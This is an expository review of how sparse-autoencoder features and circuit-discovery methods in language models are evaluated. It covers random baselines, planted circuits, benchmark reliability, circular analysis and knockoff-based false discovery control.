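The Frozen Decoder baseline is not fully random, because it still has a trained encoder with about 170 million weights. The interpretability score depends only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, so a good score for this baseline is not very surprising. The Frozen Encoder is the better control for this test, and it does much worse, with only about 30 percent of its features scoring above 0.7.

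The reverse applies to causal editing, which changes the activations along the decoder's directions. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to change the target fact but leave every other fact alone. For example, one of the Llama baselines explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing, but still scored 0.485 on causal editing. When scores are measured from 0.5, the Frozen Decoder in the table has only about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage.

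This low point also makes two of the three layers uninformative about editing. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scores 0.512, and the one in Llama scores 0.533. The baselines score nearly as high, but the trained SAEs themselves barely beat an edit that does nothing.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder matches the trained SAE on editing, but it is much less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any other direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the decoder can still learn a lot under this constraint.

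Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary true feature lying within the permitted range of any direction is about 5 in 10³¹⁶. This rules out close alignment, but a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowered the editing score only to 0.681. Under that limit, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.31.

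### Whether the SAEs or the tests are at fault

Korznikov and colleagues offer limited evidence that SAEs learn little beyond their random starting point. Their JumpReLU SAE explained 80 percent of the variance after 5 percent of its training, compared with 86 percent at the end, while most of its directions had hardly moved. But they measured the directions only during the first tenth of training. By the end of that period, typical similarities to the starting point had fallen to about 0.8, and they may have kept falling.

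The other reading is that the tests are poor at telling good SAEs from bad ones. Korznikov and colleagues favour this reading and describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation rather than of SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, supports them with an audit of SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. He rescored the same SAE with different random seeds, compared scores with the ground truth on synthetic data, and checked whether scores could distinguish SAEs at different stages of training.

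Chanin recommends against using two of the SAEBench tests because they failed badly, and he found the others noisier than researchers had assumed. A version of sparse probing was the most reliable, but it still separated variants of one SAE architecture poorly, and the frozen baselines are roughly that kind of variant. He measured how well the scores separate SAEs on only one model, Gemma-2-2B, so that finding may not hold for other models, though a comparison of four SAEs suggests that the noise is similar across models.

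A feature can also have an accurate description and a high interpretability score but miss many of the cases described. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model passages that activate a feature, had it write similar ones, and measured how often the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages. Human judges couldn't distinguish most of the passages that failed to activate a feature from real examples. The usual score doesn't penalise these failures because its negative examples are random passages rather than near misses.

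Using a fully untrained SAE would avoid the dispute about trained parts, but some scores also fail to rank trained SAEs above untrained ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained and untrained SAEs on labelled photographs. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on CKNNA, a measure of whether two representations give items the same nearest neighbours.

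Both readings are probably partly right. The artificial data is good evidence that an SAE can miss most of the true features. The results on language models are better evidence about the tests than about SAEs, especially since scores on a test tend to fall when the part it depends on is frozen.

Neither result applies directly to annotation rates. In *RumiFold*, outside labels did separate trained features from those of an untrained dictionary. A similar test for Geneformer should use a frozen encoder, because the encoder determines when a feature fires and therefore which genes are its top 20. If only the decoder were frozen, the trained encoder would still determine those genes.

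### Simulated gene expression

The planted features in the first experiment were independent, but real genes are not. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, simulated gene expression in several steps:

1. Draw values for 100 hidden gene programs, called X.
2. Add one of three kinds of laboratory noise, B, to get X′.
3. Switch programs on or off according to which of 40 cell types the cell belongs to, to get X″.
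4. Add up the active programs to get counts for 20,000 genes, called Y. Each program has a 10 percent chance of affecting any given gene.

Schuster trained an ordinary autoencoder on 90,000 simulated cells, then trained SAEs on its compressed representation. She measured the recovery of each variable by its highest correlation with any SAE feature. The table compares SAEs with three older methods for a representation of 150 numbers. The SAE values are averages over dictionaries 20 to 500 times that size.

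| Variable | SAE | PCA | ICA | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X″, the programs after switching | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| X′, the programs with noise | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| X, the original programs | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| B, the laboratory noise | 0.65 | 0.56 | −0.01 | 0.62 |

The table leaves out the cell-type patterns because most of their values are negative, which is hard to interpret for a maximum correlation.

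The SAEs did best on X″, the variables that directly determine the gene counts. Schuster writes that the SAEs could recover X″ and Y almost perfectly, especially with larger dictionaries, although the average for X″ in the table is only 0.74. The SAEs did not recover the original programs. The autoencoder's representation may have lacked some information about these programs, but ICA and PCA still found more information about them than the SAEs. She concludes that SAEs have no advantage over simpler methods for recovering variables that researchers already know to look for, even though an SAE provides thousands of candidates and the other methods provide far fewer.

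For the same reason, a match with a known program in real cells could be weaker evidence than it looks. An SAE feature may capture the combined result of a program, a cell type and laboratory noise, which could correlate well with a pathway without representing whatever controls it.

Schuster also checked whether SAE features recovered the links between programs and genes. The best-matching features covered on average 75 to 95 percent of the genes that a program affects, depending on the threshold for a link. But the measure doesn't penalize a feature for including genes outside the program. If the loosest threshold treats 80 percent of all feature-gene pairs as linked, an average feature would cover about 80 percent of any program's genes by chance. Shuffling the true links would show how much of the coverage exceeds chance.

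The best SAE type also differs between the two simulations. In a small version of Schuster's, with three hidden variables, TopK had the worst balance between recovery and redundant features. Her TopK settings allowed at least 5 percent of features to be active, while Korznikov and colleagues used the correct 0.6 percent. TopK may do well only when researchers know how sparse the data is, which they have to guess in a real model. Its advantage also disappeared on Gemma, where frozen versions of TopK were again competitive with the trained one.

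### Similar scores, different features

A good benchmark score doesn't show that another SAE trained on the same model would find the same features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a version trained on 500 million. Many scores hardly changed. For one ReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the interpretability score was 0.703 with 5 million tokens and 0.712 with 500 million, and the causal editing score was slightly higher with less data.

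To compare the features themselves, they paired each feature in the smaller run with one in the reference run to maximize total similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. A feature had a counterpart if both pairings gave it the same partner. It counted as shared only if both similarities were also above 0.7.

| SAE type | Training tokens | Features with a counterpart | Shared features |
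|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

A feature's counterpart can have a quite different meaning. In one pair with moderate similarity, the feature from the smaller run responds to medical topics, while its counterpart responds to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both features respond to comparative words, such as those followed by "than".

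The counterpart figures may overstate how much training reproduces. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, both features have the same index number in dictionaries of many thousands of features. That would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random values. If they did, some features may be paired because they never moved far from a common starting point.

The comparison also gives no upper limit for the overlap to expect, because it varies the amount of data instead of repeating the full run. If two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens with different seeds shared only 30 percent of their features, 28.9 percent would be close to the best possible result. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs with different seeds learned substantially different features from the same data. In another study they cite, the unstable features contributed little to reconstruction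 and fell into groups that together covered the same directions in every run. By that explanation, the SAEs find the same information but divide it into features differently.

This matters for annotations because a database match applies to a single feature. Schuster found GO terms for 75 percent of the active features in an SAE trained on Geneformer, and for 82 percent in one trained on a smaller model, multiDGD. All 2,499 terms found in multiDGD also appeared in Geneformer. But when she paired the features by their terms, the average overlap between the paired features' term lists was only 0.16, where 1 means the lists are identical.

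She counted any term with a p-value below 0.01, which is lenient when testing thousands of terms, so some of the shared terms are probably chance matches. The two models also differ in design and training data, so their results would likely disagree more than those of two runs on one model. Still, two dictionaries can cover the same terms even when few of their features correspond, so a stable annotation rate is not evidence that any particular labelled feature would appear again.

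## Circuits tested against random circuits and known circuits

Kendiukhov could compare the edges of his circuits with database terms, but no database lists which parts of a language model work together. Researchers instead compare a proposed circuit with random circuits from the same model, or they build a model containing a circuit they chose and check whether a discovery method finds it, much as Korznikov and colleagues did with planted features.

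### Three properties of an ideal circuit

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) treat a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers (which process each position separately). Each edge carries one node's output to another's input. Every circuit must connect the model's input to its output. To run a circuit by itself, they replace the values on edges outside it with zero or with activations from an altered prompt.

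They tested six circuits. Two come from synthetic models whose circuits are known by construction. Researchers found the other four in trained models:

- The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "ley" after "Durs" when "Dursley" has already appeared.
- The docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function.
- The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit predicts "Mary" in a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives something away.
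- The greater-than circuit completes a phrase like "from 1973 to 19" with a later year.

An ideal circuit preserves the model's behaviour. To test whether a circuit does this, Shi and colleagues count how often it scores higher on an input than the full model does. The null hypothesis is that this happens on 40 to 60 percent of inputs, and the reference distribution is binomial.

The behaviour should also be localised in the circuit, so the rest of the model should be useless for the task. Shi and colleagues remove the circuit and test whether the remaining model's scores still depend on the full model's scores for the same inputs. Their statistic, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), can detect nonlinear relationships. They build its reference distribution by shuffling the full model's scores among the inputs.

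Finally, an ideal circuit has no superfluous edges. Shi and colleagues measure each edge's effect as the average absolute change in the circuit's score when the edge is removed. Nobody knows beforehand which edges are superfluous, so they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the newly added edges and record the change. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times to get a reference distribution. For each edge in the circuit, they then calculate the share of random edges that have a smaller effect. The circuit fails if this share is significantly below 90 percent for any edge, after a Bonferroni correction.

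| Circuit | Preserves behaviour (share of inputs where it beats the model) | Localised (p-value) | No superfluous edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, share of "x" tokens | Pass (identical scores) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Synthetic, reversing a sequence | Pass (identical scores) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Disputed |
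| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (0.000) | Fail |

Shi and colleagues contradict themselves about the docstring circuit. In their main results, they report that it passed the test for having no superfluous edges, but in an appendix they write that it failed and that fewer than half of its edges stood out from the random ones.

In all three tests the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit can pass because there is too little data to reject that hypothesis. This may have helped the induction circuit. Its dataset has only 40 text sequences, and its HSIC rounds to 0.001, the same as for the IOI and docstring circuits, which failed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the tests pass a circuit that is not ideal.

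The behaviour test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scores slightly below the model on every input fails, while one that scores far above it on half the inputs and far below it on the rest passes.

### Comparison with random circuits

Two more lenient tests check whether a circuit is better than a random one. Shi and colleagues build each random circuit by adding paths that follow random edges from the model's input to its output, until the circuit has at least the required number of edges. The requirement can match the proposed circuit's edge count or exceed it, and a higher requirement makes the comparison harder.

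The sufficiency test checks whether a proposed circuit reproduces the full model's scores more closely than random circuits do. With 100 random circuits and a target of 90 percent, the proposed circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to pass at p < 0.05. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90 percent of the model's edges. The docstring and induction circuits beat random circuits with 30 percent of the edges.

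This does not mean that the IOI and greater-than circuits are better, because large circuits can beat large random ones much more easily than small circuits can beat small random ones. If the behaviour depends on every edge of a circuit, a random circuit can match it only by containing all of those edges. A random circuit that includes each edge with 90 percent probability has a 35 percent chance of containing a given 10-edge circuit, but only a 0.003 percent chance of containing a given 100-edge circuit.

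The partial necessity test compares the damage from removing the proposed circuit with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuit's edges came from outside the proposed circuit, and all but the docstring circuit passed when they could come from anywhere in the model. But when removal meant substituting activations from an altered prompt, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

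A circuit can also outperform random circuits while including many unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on how well either circuit reproduced the model.

The random circuits are the same size as the proposed one and also connect input to output, but they are not matched on how strongly their edges affect the model. A stricter control would match that too, because a circuit could beat typical random circuits by including a few edges that matter for almost any task.

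### Compiling a program into a transformer

The synthetic models in these tests come from a compiler called Tracr, which Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe in *Tracr*. It converts programs in RASP, a small language designed to resemble the operations of a transformer (the architecture behind most language models), into the weights of one. A RASP program can change the value at each position separately, which is a job for an MLP layer, or combine values from several positions, which is a job for an attention head. Compilation has six steps:

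1. Turn the program into a graph of operations.
2. Work out which values each variable can take.
3. Translate each operation into an MLP block or an attention head.
4. Assign these parts to layers so that every operation comes after those it depends on.
5. Give each variable its own dimensions in the activations and stack the layers.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

One example program calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", an MLP layer outputs 1 for each "x" and 0 for every other token, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages these values up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The circuit is known exactly because the compiler set every weight.

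### Training a network around a known circuit

Most weights in a compiled model are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions, so there is no superposition. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead provides 86 small, ordinary-looking transformers trained to follow known circuits. Of these, 85 are based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

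Their training method uses interchange interventions. They run a network on one input but replace one component's activation with its value from a second input. They make the same swap in the corresponding part of the compiled model and train the network to produce the same output. A strictness penalty applies when swapping a component that corresponds to nothing in the circuit makes the answer wrong. Without this penalty, these components took over part of the computation. A third penalty keeps the network accurate when there is no swap.

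The 16 models in the main evaluation scored 100 percent on both kinds of swap in validation data. Swapping a component outside the circuit almost never changed the output, but setting some of those components to zero did change it, and in a few tasks this happened quite often. Gupta and colleagues accept that the planted circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", though many researchers consider setting components to zero, known as zero ablation, an unreliable test.

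Replacing all components outside the circuit with their averages at the same time gave accuracies of 63 to 100 percent on the 14 classification tasks. For the program that calculates the share of "x" tokens, no output stayed within 0.05 of the original, and 84 percent stayed within 0.25, a large error for a number between 0 and 1.

Replacing many components at once can push activations outside their normal range, so this doesn't prove the planted circuits are wrong. But the original training swapped only one outside component at a time, which allows several of them to compensate for one another. For 69 later models, Gupta and colleagues swapped about half of the outside components at once to discourage this.

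### From edge scores to a ROC curve

A discovery method scores every edge by how likely it is to belong to the circuit. Researchers keep the edges that score above a threshold and compare them with the planted circuit. The true positive rate is the share of circuit edges that they keep, and the false positive rate is the share of other edges that they keep. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.

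Suppose a model has eight edges, three of them in the circuit, and a method ranks the circuit edges first, second and fifth.

| Edges kept | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

The area under this curve, the AUROC, is 2/3 × 2/5 + 1 × 3/5 = 13/15 ≈ 0.87. This is the fraction of pairs of one circuit edge and one non-circuit edge in which the circuit edge ranks higher.

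A high AUROC can hide a poor result when circuit edges are rare. If 20 of 1,000 edges are in the circuit and a method ranks them directly below 49 wrong ones, the AUROC is 0.95, but none of the top 20 edges are in the circuit. Precision at the size of the true circuit, here 20 edges, would be zero.

### How the methods scored on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues compared five discovery methods on their 16 main models. ACDC works backwards from the output and deletes each edge whose removal changes the result by less than a threshold. Subnetwork probing (SP) learns which nodes or edges it can mask while keeping the behaviour. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once. EAP-IG improves this estimate by averaging gradients over several steps between the original activations and those from an altered prompt.

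| Compared with ACDC | p-value | Chance that ACDC's AUROC is higher on random tasks |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 91% |
| SP on nodes | 0.0004 | 74% |
| SP on edges | 0.028 | 54% |
| EAP-IG | 0.10 | 56% |

Gupta and colleagues name an unpaired test, but that test would give a p-value of about 0.7 with 16 models and a 54 percent chance. The figures fit a paired test on the same tasks, which is the better choice. A Bonferroni correction for the ten pairwise comparisons among the five methods would require p below 0.005, so ACDC's small lead over SP on edges is not firmly established.

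The benchmark showed a difference between ACDC and SP on nodes, where an earlier comparison based mostly on circuits found by hand had shown a tie. The earlier result is out of date, at least for small models that run simple algorithms.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, cover larger models as well, up to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For these there is no known circuit, so they measure how well a discovered circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, which they call faithfulness:

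f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures the preference for the right answer over the answer to an altered prompt, C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. Two scores summarise f across circuits with 0.1 to 100 percent of the edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of f, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so a CMD of 0 is best.

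They also trained their own network with a planted IOI circuit, using Gupta and colleagues' method. The table shows its AUROC beside the CMD for the same task in two ordinary models.

| Method | AUROC, planted circuit | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
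| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned edge mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Plain EAP did worst on InterpBench but came close to the best methods in Mueller and colleagues' comparison, so its poor reputation from the earlier benchmark looks outdated. The comparison did not include ACDC. Because it used only one planted circuit, small differences in AUROC mean little. Random scores should average 0.5 but got 0.44, which gives some idea of how much chance affects the results.

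The two kinds of measure also disagree. Exact patching does best on GPT-2 but worse than chance on the planted circuit, even though it measures each edge's effect directly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, or that the effects of removing edges one at a time poorly predict the effect of removing several together. Reversing its ranking of the edges would give 0.72, so its scores contain information about the circuit, perhaps with the wrong sign.

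The random baseline for CMD is very weak. A circuit that recovers nothing with up to half of the edges, and everything with all of them, has an area under the curve of 0.5 × (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, which is GPT-2's random score. Half of the model's edges, chosen at random, therefore seem to restore almost none of the behaviour, so beating this baseline is weak evidence for a particular circuit.

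Later work has beaten some of MIB's scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new methods from three teams. The best of them on CPR averages the scores of four existing methods, and reached 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 and 1.88 in Qwen 2.5. Another team discarded edges whose effect changed sign between random resamples of the data, and achieved CMD scores of 0.02 and 0.01.

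The improvement is smaller than it looks in Arad and colleagues' tables. Their baseline figures match MIB's results on the public test set, while the new methods were run on the private one. On the private set, the best baselines had CPRs of 2.39 and 1.73. A CPR above 1 means many of the circuits score the right answer higher, relative to the wrong one, than the full model does. High CPRs are useful for finding components that help with a task, but they aren't evidence of a more accurate circuit.

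Arad and colleagues report no AUROC on the planted circuit for any new method, so 0.81 is still the highest in their table. Finding the right edges also doesn't explain what they do. MIB and similar benchmarks test only whether a method can locate a circuit, so *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for explanations, built on InterpBench.

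### Whether planted circuits are realistic

A method could do well on planted circuits and badly on natural ones, because training may produce networks very different from those with planted circuits. Lindner and colleagues partly address this by compressing a compiled model's activations into fewer dimensions, which forces its variables into superposition. Gupta and colleagues object that compression leaves the unused components at zero.

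Their own networks are more realistic than Tracr models. For one task, the weight distribution of their network diverged from that of a normally trained network by 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the Tracr model. They also removed the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds and tracked accuracy. Accuracy in their networks had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy in normally trained ones, compared with 0.57 for Tracr models. But their networks are still tiny, and each runs only one algorithm.

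A failure on planted circuits is a good reason to investigate a method but not enough to reject it, because the training can create difficulties of its own. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple networks will also fail on large language models. But they found that their networks had very small gradients, which may explain why EAP did badly on them, and EAP reproduces GPT-2's behaviour well in MIB.

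### Several circuits for one behaviour

The evaluation also assumes there is one true circuit to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit and found several that reproduced the same network's behaviour with zero error. A single circuit could also have more than one valid interpretation.

There are similar results for larger models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, a discovery method finds different but functionally interchangeable circuits when the input data changes. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. In that study, zero ablation and replacement with activations from other inputs disagreed completely about the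 same neurons.

If a model has two circuits for a task, removing one leaves the other working, so a real circuit fails Shi and colleagues' localisation test. This redundancy can also hide edges from methods that remove one edge at a time, because each removal has little effect. It affects the sufficiency test less, because a circuit only has to reproduce the model's behaviour better than random circuits do, even if another circuit can do the same task.

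For planted circuits, the strictness penalty is meant to rule out alternative circuits. It does this only to the extent that training succeeded, and only for whole attention heads and MLP layers, so there could still be several circuits within a head. For natural models, researchers can repeat circuit discovery on resampled data and report how often each edge reappears. If the circuits differ but are interchangeable, the evidence supports a claim about the computation but not about which edges perform it.

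### Circuits found by hand

Before planted circuits were available, researchers mostly judged automatic methods by whether they recovered circuits found by hand. Those circuits are not independent ground truth, because people find them using much the same ablation experiments as the automatic methods. The hand-found circuits may also be incomplete. Gupta and colleagues swapped single components of GPT-2 on 10,000 IOI prompts and found that some components outside the published circuit affected the output more than some inside it.

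| IOI circuit | Average effect, components inside | Average effect, components outside |
|---|---|---|
| Found by hand in GPT-2 | 2.8% of outputs changed | 0.9% |
| Planted in a small network | Median of 99% | Median of 0% |

The first MLP layer is missing from the GPT-2 figures. Swapping it changed 99.9 percent of outputs, but the original study did not examine it, so ACDC's benchmark treats it as outside the circuit. A method that correctly includes the layer would score lower for doing so.

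The hand-found circuits that Shi and colleagues tested reproduced the model's behaviour much better than random circuits did, which partly supports hand-found circuits. Finding the same edges with an automatic method is a useful replication, although both methods could make the same mistake. A hand-found circuit can also be used as the design for a planted one, as when Gupta and colleagues trained a simplified IOI circuit into a new network. The planted circuit can serve as ground truth there whether or not GPT-2 works that way.

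## Selecting features by their label and testing the label on fresh data

Few features have a planted answer to check against. To find out whether a model represents a concept, researchers usually search the dictionary for the feature that best matches the concept, then report how good the match is. If they measure the match on the same data they searched, the match will look better than it is, because the search favours features that matched partly by luck.

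### The best of 5,000 noise features

A simulation with pure noise shows how large the effect can be. It uses 100 texts about law and 100 about other subjects. Each text gets a random value for each of 5,000 features, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so none of the features has anything to do with law. For each feature, the simulation subtracts the average on the other texts from the average on the legal texts, then keeps the feature with the largest difference.

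For a single feature, this difference varies around zero with a standard deviation of √(1/100 + 1/100), or 0.14. The largest of 5,000 such differences averages about 3.7 standard deviations. The table gives the expected results over many runs.

| Features searched | Average difference for the best one | Typical p-value | Its average difference on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.014 | 0 |
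| 500 | 0.43 | 0.0014 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.52 | 0.00014 | 0 |

Viewed on its own, a feature with a difference of 0.52 and a p-value of 0.00014 would look like a good law feature. On 200 new texts, its difference would usually be between −0.28 and 0.28.

A Bonferroni correction for 5,000 tests requires a p-value below 0.00001, so it would usually reject this feature. But it doesn't correct the estimated strength of the features that pass. Suppose one feature really responds to law, with a true difference of 0.3. It can pass only if its measured difference is above 0.60, so whenever it passes, it will look at least twice as strong as it is.

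### Circular analysis

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) use the term "double dipping" for using one dataset for both selection and analysis. They demonstrated it with brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the data to pick voxels that differed between any two conditions. They then split the data in half, trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other.

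The classifier identified both the type of object and the task with over 90 percent accuracy, where chance was 50 percent. It did equally well on random numbers in place of the scans. When the voxels were selected without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, it fell to chance for the task and to about 75 percent for the type of object, so only the finding about object type was real. The original analysis did have separate training and test data, but the test data had already influenced which voxels were included.

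Selection can also distort a real effect. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They selected voxels that were more active in A than in D, with a valid correction for multiple testing, and then compared A with B in those voxels. In 20 of 100 simulations, they found a false difference between A and B at p < 0.05. This happened because voxels at the edge of the region were more likely to be selected if noise had raised their response to A.

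Of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis that used the same data for selection and testing, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues don't think all of these papers are wrong, because the distortion may be small or may not affect the main claim.

The same error can occur without selecting a single best feature. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who group neurons by their activity before a treatment and then find that the quiet ones became more active. Some of those neurons were quiet only by chance, so they would have become more active even without the treatment. Grouping an SAE's features by their activation before fine-tuning would cause the same problem.

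Selecting features doesn't bias the test if the selection criterion is independent of the test result under the null hypothesis. For example, a researcher can keep the 500 most active features and then test which of them respond to law, provided that a feature's overall activity doesn't make a chance difference between legal and other texts more likely.

Fresh data removes only the circularity that comes from noise. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* distinguishes circular analysis of noise from circular analysis of existing knowledge, which can be just as hard to notice. For example, testing on new cells would not have fixed Kendiukhov's shared-term rate, because features chosen for having many annotation terms would still have many terms.

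### Shuffling the whole search

One remedy is a permutation test that repeats the whole search after each shuffle of the labels and records the best feature's score. The original best score is then compared with these scores instead of with an average feature's score. In the noise simulation, the best scores on shuffled labels would also average 0.52, so the original best score would not stand out.

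Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used this null on Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model. They asked it 20 introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, and 20 practical ones, such as how to change a tyre, and collected 100 answers to each. They then compared the average activation of about 32,000 SAE features on 1,633 introspective answers that used words like "consciousness" and "reality" with their average activation on 1,994 practical answers.

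The largest difference was 31.55. Across 200 shuffles of the answers, the largest difference averaged 1.43, and in 95 percent of the shuffles it was between 0.60 and 3.34. None reached 31.55, so the p-value is 1/201, or just under 0.005.

They used a different score to choose which features to study in detail, and the feature with the largest difference wasn't among them. This doesn't matter much, because the same null distribution applies to every feature in the dictionary. Any difference above 3.34 is larger than at least 97 percent of the shuffled maxima, and the top feature by their score had a difference of 11.87.

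Their version of the test uses raw activations, so features that fire strongly dominate the maxima, and a weak but reliable feature has little chance of passing. Dividing each feature's difference by its standard error would give features a more equal chance.

The shuffle also treats almost 4,000 answers as independent when they come from only 40 questions. For example, a feature that fires on soup recipes will appear in most of the 100 answers to one question, and shuffling individual answers spreads those answers evenly across both groups. Shuffling whole questions would keep each question's answers together and produce larger maximum differences. The observed difference of 31.55 may well still exceed those maxima, but its 22-fold ratio to the average shuffled maximum probably overstates the evidence.

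### Why a label can pass and still mislead

Neither beating the shuffled maxima nor matching a database shows how a feature affects the model's output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a feature whose label fits the texts it fires on but may not fit its effects.

They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" because the answers that activated it most contained phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They then steered the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations as it generated text. If the label described what the feature causes, larger multiples should have produced more disclaimers. They asked the model eight questions about its nature and collected 12 answers to each question at every steering strength.

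| Steering strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Disclaimers became rarer in both directions. At +500, the model instead described itself as deep in contemplation and introspection. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the direction controls something broader than the feature's label, which describes the texts in which the feature is normally active.

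The evidence from this model is mixed. With steering at +500, only 12 of the 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and had a normal range of vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. Some of the fall in disclaimers may therefore come from damage to the model's writing. The disclaimer rate also started at 87.5 percent, which left little room for it to rise.

They found a cleaner case in Gemma-2-2B-it. Steering a similar feature to −200 lowered the disclaimer rate from 97.2 to 61.1 percent and raised the share of answers using a collective "we" from 5.6 to 100 percent. Almost 89 percent of the answers were still well written. But the label predicts fewer disclaimers when the feature is suppressed. Only the "we" was unexpected, and the model had to write something in place of the disclaimers.

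These cases show that a label can fail to predict the effects of steering, but not how often this happens. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features with a rule they set in advance. The rule flagged one feature, which they rejected after reading the outputs. It also missed the disclaimer feature.

### Knockoffs

A null of maxima is strict because it is designed to avoid selecting even one false feature. Researchers who want a longer list and can accept some errors can control the false discovery rate (FDR) instead. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this but needs a valid p-value for every feature, which is hard to get when thousands of correlated features are used to predict the same label. Model-X knockoffs avoid p-values by comparing each feature with a synthetic counterpart.

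Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to SAEs. Each feature gets a knockoff, an artificial variable that satisfies two conditions:

- Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the variables unchanged. A knockoff therefore has the same correlations with the other features as its original does.
- Given the real features, the knockoffs contain no further information about the label. Building them without looking at the labels ensures this.

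If the features follow a multivariate bell curve with covariance matrix Σ, the knockoffs are:

X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + noise

X holds the feature values after subtracting their averages, with one row per text. The noise has covariance 2S − SΣ⁻¹S, where S is a diagonal matrix that controls how much each knockoff differs from its original. Larger values in S make real features easier to tell from their knockoffs, but highly correlated features force these values to be small. The knockoffs are then nearly identical to the originals, and the method misses many real features.

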